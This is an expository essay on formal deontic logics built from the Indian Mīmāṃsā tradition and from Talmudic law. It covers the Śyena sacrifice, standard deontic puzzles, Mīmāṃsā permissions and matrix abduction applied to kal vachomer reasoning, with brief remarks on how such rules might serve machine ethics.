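For Prabhākara, every Vedic command binds the people it addresses, and a desire only identifies who they are. He also treated the desire to kill as a decision that is irreversible and already amounts to violence. The Śyena command is therefore a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the duty to apologize for a broken promise. Gulisano reports that Śālikanātha, a follower of Prabhākara from about the ninth century, insisted that the command addresses only people already in the forbidden condition of being willing to kill. Performing the Śyena does not cancel the penalty for harming, but achieving the evil result in the Vedic way is better than achieving it in some other way.

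Prabhākara also wrote that a prescription "regards what has to be done" but "does not say that it has to be done". In 1926, the scholar Theodor Stcherbatsky dismissed this idea as meaningless. It makes sense in the model, because the duty to perform the Śyena holds for everyone in the right-hand column, but nothing in the Veda requires anyone to be in that column.

The formulas do not capture all of this. In state 5, a man wants his enemy dead but harms nobody. According to the table, he has kept the ban, and his only fault is not performing the killing ritual. Prabhākara would have said that he did violence when he made his decision. A fifth formula, □(d → h), would record that view and remove state 5. The set would still be consistent because state 1 remains. Without this formula, the idea that the desire is itself a violation appears only in the logicians' commentary.

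Kumārila took the Śyena to be an elective sacrifice, a guaranteed method for getting a particular result. A person who leaves out such a sacrifice only misses the result. In his logic, line 2 becomes E(s/d), where E marks an act that the Veda recommends to those who want its result. No axiom connects E with obligation or prohibition, so state 5 is now as acceptable as state 1. Gulisano adds another argument from Kumārila's school, that because the result is itself forbidden, the desire for it could never be the condition of a real obligation. For Kumārila, then, the ritual works, but no one is obliged to perform it, and the ban on harm means that no one should.

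His logic does not quite give that answer for someone who desires to kill. F(s/⊤) follows, as before, but F(s/d), "the Śyena is forbidden given that you desire to kill", does not, because no axiom extends a prohibition to a more specific condition.

Maṇḍana turned commands into descriptions of what actions bring about. Van Berkel and colleagues write I(a/r/c) for "action a is an instrument for result r in circumstances c" and define it by four requirements:

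- whenever c holds, performing a guarantees r;
- c is possible;
- when c holds, the agent can perform a;
- when c holds, the agent can refrain from a.

The Śyena command becomes I(Śyena/death/d). The ban on harm becomes the statement that harming is an instrument for accumulating bad karma in all circumstances. These include circumstances in which someone desires to kill, so the Śyena is such an instrument too. If it does not also reduce bad karma, F(Śyena/d) follows. Van Berkel and colleagues use a model with three states to confirm that the statements are consistent. From a state in which the agent desires to kill, the agent can move either to a state with the Śyena, a death, harm and bad karma, or to a state with none of these.

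Maṇḍana is the only one of the three who accepts that there is a real conflict. The Śyena brings the would-be killer a result he wants, but also bad karma, which every rational being wants to avoid. Maṇḍana held that the ritual works, but that no rational person would perform it, because bad karma is incomparably worse than any worldly result is good. However, the logic does not rank desires. Van Berkel and colleagues place this comparison on the "meta-level", outside the formal system, so a machine with only Maṇḍana's formulas could derive both consequences of the Śyena but would have no way to choose between them.

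### Positions that remain informal

Van Berkel and colleagues describe several other solutions only in prose. The most important comes from Śabara, whose commentary all three authors accepted as fundamental. He held that the Veda mostly prescribes things that fit its overall purpose, and that readers should disregard the occasional prescription that clashes with it. The Śyena clashes because that purpose includes avoiding violence. For Śabara the ritual itself clashes with the Veda, whereas Kumārila located the clash in the ritual's result.

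A logic of Śabara's position would have to filter out the commands that clash with the overall purpose. Van Berkel and colleagues say that this purpose "seems hard to formalize", because the texts do not state it. They suggest identifying it as whatever purpose the prescriptions convey once the local conflicts are eliminated. But this is circular, because a reader needs to know the purpose to decide which commands to eliminate. A translator could avoid the circle by adding the premise that the Veda aims at non-violence, but that would decide the Śyena case in advance.

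The rival Sāṅkhya school held that a prohibition simply outweighs a conflicting prescription. This view looks easier to formalize, but van Berkel and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out the properties of the operators from the Sanskrit. Gaṅgeśa, whose position Guhe has formalized, thought that a prescribed action must also do more good than harm, which the Śyena does not.

Other authors disagreed with the verdict itself. Veṅkaṭanātha, who lived around 1300, regarded the whole Veda as God's will, so he could not set any part of it aside. He thought that a person determined to kill should use the Śyena, because it causes the enemy less suffering and brings the killer a smaller karmic penalty. He thought it could even be obligatory against someone about to do great damage. In the twentieth century, U. T. Vīrarāghavācārya restricted the command to enemies who are ready to attack, which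 makes it a rule about self-defence or the defence of others. Anyone testing a formal system against the verdict on the Śyena must therefore first choose whose verdict to use.

### What the consistency costs

Consistency is easy to achieve in the logics of Prabhākara and Kumārila because, as Van Berkel and colleagues acknowledge, two commands contradict each other there only if their contents conflict and their conditions are equivalent. Suppose a text forbade all harm and also commanded people to harm their neighbours on Tuesdays. With t for "it is Tuesday", F(h/⊤) and O(h/t) are consistent for the same reason as the Śyena formulas, since it need not be Tuesday. The consistency proof therefore gives no particular support to Prabhākara's explanation, because it works for any condition that might not hold, whether or not the condition concerns wrongdoing.

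The other drawback is that these two logics, like basic Mīmāṃsā deontic logic, lack detachment. Van Berkel and colleagues left out both forms on purpose. They reject deontic detachment, which derives one duty from another, partly because it would upset the order of a ritual. Suppose one ought to offer to Agni once one has offered to Soma, and to offer to Soma once one has milked the cow. Deontic detachment would yield a duty to offer to Agni once one has milked the cow, without the requirement to offer to Soma first.

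Van Berkel and colleagues reject factual detachment, the inference from a condition being met to the duty itself, because Prabhākara and Kumārila do not conclude that a man who desires to kill has a duty to perform the Śyena. This fits Prabhākara's remark about what a prescription does not state. But van Berkel and colleagues are not consistent on this point. They also write that, for someone in the bad condition, the duty "becomes incumbent upon one", and that in Prabhākara's theory a person who meets the conditions of a sacrifice must perform it, which sounds like detachment.

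The logics also include a restricted rule of detachment as a theorem, although Van Berkel and colleagues say they have good reasons to do without it. The rule applies only when the condition holds necessarily. Such a condition is equivalent to ⊤, so the axiom about equivalent conditions turns O(A/B) into O(A/⊤).

Leaving out detachment is more faithful to some commands than to others. It is faithful to Kumārila's reading of the Śyena, since he thought the command created no duty at all. It is much less convincing for occasional sacrifices, such as the one a man should perform when a son is born. According to Gulisano, a father who fails to complete it suffers an undesirable consequence. It would be odd to say that he has a duty given that a son has been born, and that a son has indeed been born, but that nothing follows about what he ought to do. The logicians have rejected detachment for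 every command on evidence from a case in which the conclusion would be a duty to kill.

Omitting detachment is a defect in a specification, whether or not it is faithful to the source. Ciabattoni and colleagues suggest that extensions of their logic could help with machine ethics, for example when a self-driving vehicle cannot avoid harming people and needs instructions for choosing the least bad outcome. In the eight-state model, a person who already desires to kill breaks one command in state 5, by sparing the enemy, and one in state 8, by killing him with the ritual. A machine that only counted broken commands would rate the two states equally. An engineer extending the logic would therefore have to rank the violations as well as restore detachment, as logics for artificial agents do.

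### Modern puzzles as a test

Logicians commonly test deontic logics on stock puzzles, as Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) did with their logic of permission. Van Berkel and colleagues tested the logics of Prabhākara, Kumārila and Maṇḍana on six puzzles. None of these puzzles involves a desire, so Kumārila's extra operator is not used and his logic gives the same results as Prabhākara's.

Chisholm's original puzzle has the same structure as the broken promise. Your neighbours need help, and you ought to go. If you go, you should tell them in advance that you are coming; if you stay at home, you should not tell them this. In fact, you stay at home. In the logics of Prabhākara and Kumārila, these duties do not clash, because they have different conditions and no detachment brings them together. Van Berkel and colleagues formalize "you stay at home" as □¬g, "necessarily, you do not go", and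 report that the set is consistent. But this formula makes the set inconsistent, because if going is impossible, O(g/⊤) is a duty to do the impossible, which the axioms exclude. Replacing □¬g with ¬g makes the set consistent.

The English "ought" can express either an obligation or a prohibition, and in Maṇḍana's logic the translator has to choose between them. Fulfilling an obligation reduces bad karma, while violating a prohibition brings bad karma. The puzzle contains three commands, so there are eight ways to translate it, but only four are consistent. If the translator reads the command to go as an obligation, "if you go, tell them" must also be an obligation. If the translator reads it as a prohibition on staying away, "if you do not go, do not tell them" must also be a prohibition.

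Both restrictions come from the matching definitions of obligatory and prohibited actions. An obligatory action must not also bring bad karma. If staying away brings bad karma, then staying away without telling the neighbours does too, because it is a way of staying away, so it cannot be obligatory.

In the gentle murder puzzle, which is closest to the Śyena, you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Three of the four renderings of these commands are consistent in Maṇḍana's logic. The fourth is inconsistent because it combines a prohibition on killing with an obligation to kill gently, the same combination as in Prabhākara's reading of the Śyena. Van Berkel and colleagues advise anyone who wants to treat killing as prohibited to write the other command as a prohibition on killing ungently.

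That rendering is consistent, but it gives a killer no reason to be gentle. The logic has one symbol for bad karma and no degrees of it, so gentle and brutal killing both bring bad karma, and Veṅkaṭanātha's idea of a smaller karmic penalty can't be expressed. Another consistent rendering treats both commands as obligations. Killing gently then reduces the killer's bad karma, which is not what anyone who states the puzzle means.

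The considerate assassin is a harder test, because its commands should be inconsistent in a good logic. There are three: you should not kill the witness; if you do, you should offer him a cigarette; and you should not offer anyone cigarettes. The logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, who introduced the puzzle in 1996, argued that the ban on killing is compatible with the conditional duty to offer a cigarette, but that this duty conflicts with the ban on cigarettes. In the logics of Prabhākara and Kumārila, the three commands are consistent on every rendering, because "given that you kill" and "whatever the circumstances" are different conditions. In Maṇḍana's logic, three renderings of the commands about killing are consistent. Combining each with the two versions of the ban on cigarettes gives six renderings of the whole puzzle, and five of these are inconsistent, as they should be.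 The sixth, which treats all three commands as prohibitions, is consistent. Unfortunately, it is also a natural reading for Mīmāṃsā, which connects prohibitions with penalties.

Ross's puzzle is the original form of the problem of the milk and the hut. In it, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. The logics of Prabhākara and Kumārila allow this inference because of their first axiom, but Maṇḍana's logic blocks it. Mailing the letter may reduce bad karma, but "mailing or burning" is not an instrument for reducing it, since someone could mail or burn the letter by burning it, which would not reduce bad karma.

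In the puzzle of alternative service, you should fight in the army or perform alternative service, and you should not fight. Intuitively, you should perform alternative service. In the logics of Prabhākara and Kumārila, this follows only if both commands are obligations, because only obligations combine. But van Berkel and colleagues say the command not to fight is better read as a prohibition, since it carries no reward. In Maṇḍana's logic, the only consistent rendering of the four treats both commands as prohibitions, and it gives the intuitive answer.

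Van Berkel and colleagues conclude that Maṇḍana's logic solves all six puzzles when the translator formalizes the sentences in the spirit of the Mīmāṃsā authors. This is impressive for an eighth-century theory, but someone who already knows the right answer to a puzzle can choose the rendering that produces it. A translator working on an unfamiliar code would have to decide between reward and penalty for each command without knowing the right answer.

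### Specificity and free choice

Gulisano reports that Mīmāṃsā authors first tried to resolve an apparent conflict between commands by reinterpreting them. If that failed, they suspended one command in favour of the other. As a last resort, they let the agent choose.

One ground for suspending a command is specificity, which means that a command for a narrower case overrides one for a broader case. For example, the hymn for kindling the sacrificial fire normally has 15 verses, but it has 17 if the sacrificer belongs to the Vaiśya class. The general rule stays in force for everyone else. Gulisano adds that the authors thought the exception had always been part of the command and did not amend the Veda. In their view, readers who saw a conflict had misunderstood the command.

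*Mīmāṃsā deontic reasoning using specificity* (Lellmann, Gulisano and Ciabattoni 2021) turns the principle into a proof system. The system starts from a list of facts and a list of commands as the text gives them. A command extends to more detailed descriptions of its condition, unless a conflicting command also applies there and no more specific command overrules the conflicting one. The system gives 15 verses for a tall sacrificer, because being tall triggers no other rule, and 17 for a Vaiśya. This solves the problem of the unmarried blond man, for whom basic Mīmāṃsā deontic logic (bMDL) gave no result. Piazza and Sabatini also use specificity in their logic, where one ought not to kill a dog, but ought to kill it if it is gravely attacking a child.

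However, specificity can produce the wrong answer for the Śyena. The ban on harm applies to everyone and the Śyena command only to those who desire to kill, so the command is more specific. If it is an obligation, it overrides the ban, and the would-be killer ought to perform the ritual and violates no prohibition by doing so. None of the three authors accepted this conclusion. Gulisano notes that many Mīmāṃsā authors do not count a desire as a condition that makes a command more specific. But in the formulas a desire is a propositional letter like any other, so the system compares it in the same way. The translator has to prevent the error by choosing Kumārila's reading, on which the command is only a recommendation. The ban then extends to the person who desires to kill, and the system yields the prohibition that was missing from Kumārila's own logic.

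When two commands conflict and neither has priority, the agent may choose between them, which is called vikalpa in Sanskrit. Suppose one command prescribes a rice cake for a sacrifice and another a barley cake for the same sacrifice. Making two cakes would repeat the ritual, which no text prescribes, and mixing the ingredients would violate both commands. The sacrificer therefore makes one cake, of either kind, and may choose differently next time. Mīmāṃsā authors disliked this solution because it leaves a Vedic command without effect each time and depends on a fallible person's arbitrary choice. Gulisano mentions a similar discomfort about autonomous vehicles, since few people would be satisfied with a rule that let a car hit anything when a crash is unavoidable.

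In the proof system, neither the duty to use rice nor the duty to use barley follows, but the duty to use rice or barley does. Such either-or duties also follow where the agent has no choice, for the same reason as in Ross's puzzle. Gulisano therefore detects free choice by checking which of the original commands no longer follow from the list. Gulisano also judges readings by this check, so if a passage has two possible readings, the better one loses fewer commands.

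Her example is a rite that one should perform "in the manner of its archetypal sacrifice", which involves three oblations and four priests. A second sentence forbids choosing two of those priests. If both sentences are independent commands, they apply under the same condition and conflict. The system keeps the three oblations and the other two priests and leaves the disputed pair optional, as an opponent in the Sanskrit debate also proposed. The accepted view was that the second sentence completes the first rather than giving a separate command, so the rite has two priests. The system can show that this reading is better because it gives up no part of either sentence, but the system could not have come up with the reading itself.

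### The animal sacrifice and the limits of formal methods

In a part of her thesis headed "Limits of formal methods", Gulisano discusses the conflict between a command never to physically harm another living being and a command to sacrifice an animal during an annual Vedic ritual. She compares three ways of dealing with this conflict. All three avoid free choice, so counting free choices gives no guidance on which to prefer.

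One solution is to accept the conflict and apply specificity, so that the duty to sacrifice suspends the ban during the ritual. This works, but Mīmāṃsā authors preferred not to suspend a Vedic command, especially a prohibition. Another solution is to treat the sacrifice as a mere recommendation. This removes the conflict, but the command is no longer binding, and anyone who follows it incurs the penalty for harming.

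According to Gulisano, all Mīmāṃsā authors accepted a solution that reconsiders what the ban forbids. A prohibition makes sense only if people have some reason to do the forbidden thing, so the ban must concern harm that someone does for his own advantage. Ritual killing is then a different act. If a stands for "you desire the harm for your own advantage", a translator could write the ban as F(h/a) or as F(h ∧ a/⊤), and both remove the conflict. Gulisano prefers the second because it keeps the ban general and makes clear that the Veda does not prescribe an act it elsewhere forbids.

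She concludes that in such cases formal logic can only clarify the structure of the commands and show what follows from each reading. The choice between readings depends on hermeneutic and linguistic considerations. The example also affects how the Śyena should be formalized. A man who kills an enemy because he wants him dead harms for his own advantage, so the narrower ban still covers him but not the priest who sacrifices the animal. But line 1 of the Śyena formulas, F(h/⊤), is then broader than the prohibition that Mīmāṃsā authors found in the text, and the consistency proof could not have revealed this.

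## Obligations, prohibitions and permissions that do not reduce to one another

The formulas for the Śyena used one symbol for "obligatory" and another for "forbidden". Standard deontic logic (SDL) uses only the first. It expresses "A is forbidden" as O¬A, an obligation not to do A, and "A is permitted" as ¬O¬A, the absence of such an obligation. For many modern rules this loses nothing. For example, parking on a yellow line brings the same ticket whether the rule is written as a ban on parking there or as an obligation to refrain from it.

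Standard deontic logic (SDL) treats any act that is not forbidden as permitted, so a ritual manual that never mentions whistling permits it. By axiom D, every obligatory act is also permitted. Ciabattoni and colleagues report in their 2025 study of permission that Mīmāṃsā authors accepted neither consequence. Jewish law also distinguishes between duties that SDL treats as the same.

### Two ways to forbid lying

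For Mīmāṃsā authors, obligations and prohibitions differ in the consequences of obeying and violating them. Fulfilling an obligation brings a good result, and neglecting it means missing that result. Respecting a prohibition brings no reward, but breaking it incurs a sanction, typically bad karma. Suppose a text says that one should not lie. If this is a prohibition, honest people only avoid the sanction. If it is an obligation not to lie, they earn a reward, which liars miss.

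Van Berkel and colleagues explain that a person can be rewarded for not doing something because a negative obligation involves a mental act, such as the resolve not to lie, and this act produces the reward. A man who sleeps all day tells no lies and incurs no sanction, but he earns no reward because he has not resolved to avoid lying.

The grammar of a command does not always show whether it is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. One text says that people should eat "the five five-nailed animals", which looks like an obligation. Mīmāṃsā authors held that a command must tell people something new. Since people are inclined to eat meat anyway, these authors read the sentence as a prohibition on eating any other animal.

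The logics of Prabhākara and Kumārila have separate operators for obligation (O) and prohibition (F) and define neither in terms of the other, but they have no symbol for reward, sanction or resolve. If l stands for "you lie", O(¬l/⊤) and F(l/⊤) differ only in a few inferences. For instance, fixed duties not to lie and not to steal combine into a duty to do neither, whereas prohibitions on lying and on stealing do not combine. Such differences have little to do with why Mīmāṃsā authors distinguished obligations from prohibitions.

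The sleeping man also makes ¬l true, so he counts as having done his duty. A translator could write the duty as O(r/⊤) instead, with r for "you resolve not to lie". But that formula does not require anyone to tell the truth, since people break their resolutions.

### "Better-not" permissions

A doctor tells a patient recovering from a heart attack that she may run two kilometres a day. The patient is now less free to run than before she fell ill, when no norm applied to her running. In standard deontic logic (SDL), running counts as permitted in both situations. Ciabattoni and colleagues call acts to which no norm applies "extra-normative" and reserve "permission" for cases like the doctor's, which make sense only against a background ban.

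Śabara used this idea to interpret a sentence that tells a man to marry again if his wife lacks virtue or cannot have children. He thought it could not be an obligation, because men are inclined to take as many wives as possible and would learn nothing new from the command. He concluded that it must be a permission, which implies that a man may not remarry in other cases.

A permission of this kind also marks the permitted act as the worse option. Kumārila distinguished general permissions from specific ones. A starving person who eats meat relies on a general permission to act differently in times of hardship, and incurs a small sanction that a rite of expiation can cancel. A specific permission removes the sanction. For example, the Veda prohibits eating at the house of someone who is performing a sacrifice, but permits it once they have bought the soma. Guests who eat there after the purchase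 incur no sanction, but those who decline earn a reward.

Ciabattoni and colleagues write P(A/C) for "A is permitted given C" and turn these ideas into axioms. The main ones are:

1. P(A/C) → (F(A/⊤) ∨ O(¬A/⊤)). Whatever is permitted under some condition is generally forbidden, or there is a general duty to refrain from it.
2. ¬(P(A/C) ∧ F(A/C)), ¬(P(A/C) ∧ O(¬A/C)) and ¬(P(A/C) ∧ O(A/C)). An act that is permitted under a condition is not also forbidden, negatively obligatory or obligatory under it.
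3. (P(A/C) ∧ (F(A/D) ∨ O(¬A/D))) → □(C → D). If an act is permitted in one situation and banned in another, the permission covers the narrower situation.
4. P(A/C) → Pref_C(¬A). If an act is permitted given C, then given C it is better not to do it.

Under the last part of axiom 2, an obligation to do something does not imply permission to do it. If married Brahmins must perform a ritual at dawn, telling them that they may perform it adds nothing, and the Veda contains no pointless commands.

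The first two axioms also rule out unconditional permissions. If P(A/⊤) held, axiom 1 would give F(A/⊤) or O(¬A/⊤), and axiom 2 excludes both. Ciabattoni and colleagues accept this result because they do not think Mīmāṃsā permissions are rights. For example, if the right to vote were a Mīmāṃsā permission, it would be better not to vote.

The preference in axiom 4 compares only states that are alike except for the permitted act. If every state in which people abstain from wine were better than every state in which they drink it, an abstaining murderer would do better than a harmless drinker. Pref_C(¬A) requires that no state with C and ¬A has a better counterpart with C and A, and that at least one state with C and A has a better counterpart with C and ¬A. The soma example has a model with three states. In the first two, the host has bought soma, and the guest eats only in the second. In the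 third, there is no soma and no meal. The first state is better than the second, and neither is ranked against the third.

The formal definition does not quite express this. It requires the two counterparts to agree on every formula except those equivalent to ¬A. Since A is not equivalent to ¬A, they must agree on A, and so they cannot differ in whether the guest eats. Taken literally, the second requirement always fails and nothing is ever permitted, so a system that implemented the definition as printed would never apply an exception. The intention is clear enough, and restricting the comparison to basic facts unconnected with the permitted act would probably capture it.

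The logic blocks one version of Ross's puzzle. A starving person's permission to eat meat does not become a permission to eat meat or murder someone, because no axiom extends a permission to whatever the permitted act implies. Free choice, the inference from "you may have coffee or tea" to "you may have coffee", causes more trouble. Ciabattoni and colleagues consider a version restricted to possible acts. Because eating meat is equivalent to either eating meat and murdering someone or eating meat and not murdering anyone, this version turns the permission to eat meat into a permission to eat meat and murder someone. They acknowledge that this kind of result is undesirable.

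Better-not permissions explain why some permitted acts still call for an apology, which SDL misses. Ciabattoni and colleagues discuss a speaker who has promised to attend a conference but withdraws because his daughter needs surgery. He may withdraw, but he still owes the organizers an apology, whereas an 18-year-old who is permitted to drive has no reason to apologize for driving. The speaker's apology makes sense if his permission is an exception that leaves the promise with some force. By the same reasoning, the parent who missed lunch because a child was choking might owe one too, even though the duty to the child came first.

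### The poor Brahmin

The most elaborate test comes from Vijñāneśvara, a jurist of the early twelfth century who used Mīmāṃsā principles. Brahmins may not work as warriors, merchants or servants. A Brahmin in distress may work as a warrior or merchant, but if he trades, he may not trade sesame. He must also perform rituals, which require grain, so if he has no grain, he may trade sesame for it.

With b for "he is a Brahmin", d for "he is in distress", m for "he works as a merchant", s for "he trades sesame", x for "he trades sesame for grain" and g for "he has grain", the chain of exceptions is:

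1. F(m/b)
2. P(m/b ∧ d)
3. F(s/b ∧ d ∧ m)
4. P(x/b ∧ d ∧ m ∧ ¬g)

In standard deontic logic (SDL), a Brahmin in distress would be both forbidden and permitted to trade. The dyadic operators avoid this contradiction because each line has a narrower condition than the one before. Ciabattoni and colleagues give a six-state model in which all the norms hold.

By the first axiom of permission, line 2 implies that, whatever the circumstances, working as a merchant is forbidden or there is a duty to refrain from it. The ban would therefore apply to merchants too if the model included them. This problem does not appear in the model because the person is a Brahmin in all six states. The Sanskrit principle requires only that the ban be more general than the permission, but the axiom makes the ban universal.

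The preference is also of limited help. By line 4, it is better for the Brahmin not to trade sesame, other things being equal. But this holds his lack of grain fixed, and getting grain is the whole reason for the trade. The formulas also include a duty to perform rituals, but they do not specify whether that duty justifies the trade.

### Talmudic obligations

Jewish law distinguishes positive commandments from prohibitions, and the logicians Michael Abraham, Dov Gabbay and Uri Schild based their logic of the Talmud on this distinction. They use O_T and F_T for Talmudic obligation and prohibition, and O_D and F_D for the standard ones. The standard obligation O_D(A) is equivalent to F_D(¬A), the prohibition on not doing A, but the Talmudic obligation O_T(A) is not equivalent to F_T(¬A).

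Abraham, a rabbi, explains why obligations and prohibitions do not reduce to one another in his lectures *Deontic Logic and the Relationship Between Prohibitions and Positive Commandments*. The medieval jurist and philosopher Maimonides treated the prohibition on labour and the obligation to rest as two norms, even though the same behaviour satisfies both. As in Mīmāṃsā, fulfilling an obligation earns a reward and violating a prohibition brings a sanction. A person must spend up to a fifth of their money to fulfil a positive commandment, but all of it if necessary to avoid breaking a prohibition. Abraham adds in the first lecture that some positive commandments require people to refrain and some prohibitions require them to act, so the distinction is not between acting and refraining.

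The second pair of operators, the standard ones, records the practical ruling. Suppose that saving a life on the Sabbath requires forbidden labour. The obligation to save the person and the prohibition on labour both apply, and the Talmudic operators record both. The standard operators record the ruling that one must do the labour. Abraham holds that the ordinary equivalences are correct at this second level, where "I must save him" does mean "I am forbidden not to save him". Using both pairs preserves a conflict that SDL could express only as a contradiction, and shows which norm was overridden.

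Abraham describes an argument with the legal scholar Alon Harel about whether the distinction matters outside Jewish law. Harel saw no difference between a commandment to pay taxes and a prohibition on not paying them. Abraham replied that the state punishes people who do not pay and gives no reward to those who do, so the law contains only the prohibition. He admits that the difference is hard to feel in secular law, but argues that ignoring it causes many of the paradoxes of deontic logic. That claim seems too strong, because the contradiction about the broken promise used only O, so separating F from O would not remove it.

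Abraham, Gabbay and Schild also needed a way to express advice that falls short of a duty. If you find a handkerchief with a monogram in the street, the owner may well come back for it, and you have an obligation to return it. If the handkerchief is plain and the owner has given up on it, you have no such obligation, but the Talmud still recommends trying to return it, for example by handing it to the police. The logicians write this recommendation as ¬¬O_T(return).

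Classical logic would turn this recommendation into a full duty, so the three logicians use intuitionistic logic, in which A implies ¬¬A but not the reverse. Every obligation is therefore also a recommendation, but not every recommendation is an obligation. Likewise, ¬¬F_T(A) is a weak prohibition, which advises against A without banning it.

This solution is simple, but it makes "there is no obligation" hard to write down. The obvious formula, ¬O_T(return), contradicts ¬¬O_T(return) even in intuitionistic logic. The formalization therefore has to represent the absence of a duty to return the plain handkerchief as a failure to prove O_T(return), and a program could report that absence only if its proof search were guaranteed to finish.

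The three logicians considered an explicit permission operator instead. They rejected it partly because a separate operator would lose the link between a recommendation and the full norm, and partly because, they argue, God never tells anyone in the Bible "you are allowed to do this". This seems to conflict with Genesis 9, in which God gives Noah and his sons animals to eat. A Mīmāṃsā author might have called that a permission if it followed an earlier ban on meat.

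### Who applies the rules

Van Berkel and colleagues sharply contrast Talmudic reasoning about duty, which depends on a rabbi who applies it, with the Mīmāṃsā nyāyas, which are supposed to work without human or divine mediation. They note that the Talmud's authors wanted "not a logical solution but a practical one". *Mīmāṃsā on the Vedas and Halakhah* (2013) compares the two traditions and describes the Mīmāṃsā position as a rigid divine command theory without the divine command. The Vedas have no author whose intention a reader could consult, and there is no ethics outside them by which to correct them.

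This makes Mīmāṃsā look like the better model for a machine, which has to apply its rules without an authorized interpreter present. But Prabhākara, Kumārila and Maṇḍana accepted the same basic texts and still needed three different logics, so the nyāyas did not settle what a command is, let alone what every command requires.

A more serious limitation is that nyāyas work only on a closed body of rules. Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore exclude everyday permissions from their logic, because each new remark in a conversation can change what the speakers take for granted and lead them to reinterpret what came before. A machine that follows a fixed code might have a closed body of rules, but one that also takes instructions from its users would not.

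The Talmudic side of the contrast needs qualifying too. Abraham outlines an algorithm that goes through all 613 commandments of the Torah, marks the ones that bear on a situation and looks up their combination in tables, which return a single practical instruction. He says no contradictions would remain. If so, a machine could do part of the rabbi's work, but someone would still have to fill in the tables and decide, for instance, whether the owner of a lost handkerchief has given up hope of recovering it. Abraham warns in his first lecture that a formalization can hide a problem in its assumptions instead of solving it.

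The Talmudic arrangement is probably safer to copy for a machine that receives new instructions. The machine's specification would list the norms that apply, keep them separate from the final instruction, and name the person who decides cases missing from the tables. A specification modelled on the nyāyas would have to guarantee in advance that no such case could arise.

A list of acts marked "allowed" or "forbidden" cannot capture either tradition's distinctions. Suppose a program books meals for a traveller who follows Kumārila's rules. Two hosts have offered him dinner: an ordinary neighbour, and a man who lives closer but is in the middle of a sacrifice and has just bought his soma. If the list marks both dinners as allowed, the program books the closer one. Kumārila gave two explanations of the permission to eat there. On the first, it applies only when there is no alternative, so the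 traveller has broken a rule, because he could have eaten with the neighbour. On the second, he has broken no rule but has lost the reward for declining. Marking the closer dinner as forbidden would also be wrong, because a traveller with nowhere else to eat would go hungry even though the Veda allows him the meal. Adding the condition "only if there is no other food" would satisfy the first explanation, but on the second, the list would still treat eating and declining as equally good.

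## Talmudic inference from one case to another

Anyone filling in the tables of Jewish law that Abraham's algorithm requires would soon reach cases on which the Torah gives no ruling. The Torah, the five books of Moses, mostly rules on particular cases and seldom states the principle behind them. *Die logischen Schlüsse*, a German account of rabbinic interpretation, explains that interpreters had to settle cases the lawgiver had not decided by reasoning from one case to another. They could not use deduction, which applies a general rule to an instance, because they had no general rule to apply.

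The standard list of rabbinic rules of inference, attributed to Rabbi Ishmael, contains thirteen rules. Many depend on wording, such as a phrase that occurs in two passages, but three depend on the content of the rulings.

Kal vachomer, the inference between lighter and weightier cases, is the best known of these inferences. In its biblical form, the speaker simply judges which case is weightier. Joseph's brothers argue that they would hardly steal, since they brought back money they had found in their sacks. The usual Talmudic form starts from three rulings. Two show which case is weightier, and the reasoner extends the third to that case.

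Binyan av from one text is an analogy, related to the one Islamic jurists use. It infers that two cases alike in one legal respect are probably alike in another. Binyan av from two texts generalizes from two model cases. Suppose you have seen a chair and a ball fall and want to know whether a book will. Falling does not require legs, because the ball has none, and it does not require roundness, because the chair is not round. The chair and the ball must fall because of something they share, and the book probably has it too.

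These inferences can fail even when every premise is true, and the rabbis constantly raised objections to them. Most arguments of the form "all the more so" are not deductive, but a few are. For example, someone who uncovers a pit is liable for the damage it causes, so someone who digs one is liable too, because digging a pit includes opening it.

### The bridal canopy

Jewish marriage has two stages, betrothal and marriage proper. A man can betroth a woman with money, with a document or by intercourse. The bridal canopy or intercourse can then complete the marriage. In tractate Kiddushin 5a–b of the Babylonian Talmud, Rav Huna, a third-century Babylonian rabbi, argues by kal vachomer (a fortiori) that the canopy can also bring about betrothal. He reasons that money brings about betrothal even though it does not complete a marriage, so the canopy, which does complete a marriage, surely brings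 about betrothal too.

In *Analysis of the Talmudic Argumentum A Fortiori Inference Rule*, Abraham, Gabbay and Schild (2009) turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm they call matrix abduction. (Abduction is reasoning from facts to their best explanation.) Their companion article in Hebrew, *The Logical Hermeneutic Principles as the Cornerstones of Non-Deductive Inferences*, builds the method up from the canopy passage.

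Each case becomes a row and each legal feature a column. A 1 means the case has the feature, and a 0 means it does not. The unknown ruling stays blank.

| | Completes marriage | Effects betrothal |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0 | 1 |
| Canopy | 1 | ? |

The algorithm fills the blank with 1 and looks for the simplest explanation of the whole table, then does the same with 0. If one explanation is clearly simpler, the value used for it is the answer. An explanation consists of hidden factors, which nobody has to identify. Each case has these factors at various strengths and produces a result if it has enough of every factor the result requires.

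If the blank is filled with 1, a single factor can explain all four entries. Money has this factor at strength 1 and the canopy has it at strength 2, while betrothal requires strength 1 and marriage requires strength 2.

If the blank is filled with 0, the explanation needs two factors, one for each result. With a single factor, marriage would have to require more of it than betrothal does, because money effects betrothal but not marriage. Betrothal would also have to require more of it than marriage does, because the canopy would effect marriage but not betrothal. Filling the blank with 1 requires only one factor, which is simpler, so the algorithm chooses 1 and agrees with Rav Huna.

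### How a refutation works

The Talmud objects that money, unlike the canopy, can redeem consecrated property and second tithe (a share of the harvest that the owner has to eat in Jerusalem). This objection adds a column for redemption to the table.

| | Completes marriage | Effects betrothal | Redeems tithe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Canopy | 1 | ? | 0 |

The canopy and money can now each do something the other cannot. Explaining this takes two factors whichever value fills the blank, so 1 no longer has an advantage. The objection therefore leaves open whether the canopy effects betrothal.

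Counting factors does not settle every case, so Abraham and colleagues also compare diagrams. Each column becomes a point, and identical columns share one. An arrow runs from one result to another if every case that produces the first also produces the second. They then compare four numbers, of which smaller is always simpler:

- the factors the explanation needs;
- the separate parts of the diagram;
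- the points in it;
- the most times the arrows reverse direction on the way from one point to another.

A filling is preferred only if it is at least as simple on all four measures and simpler on at least one. A fifth measure, the number of strengths a factor can take, is used only when the other four are equal.

In the table with the tithe, filling the blank with a 1 gives a connected diagram with three points and one reversal. Filling it with a 0 makes the columns for betrothal and tithe identical, so the diagram has only two points and no reversal, but it splits into two parts. Each filling is simpler than the other in some way, so the blank remains undecided.

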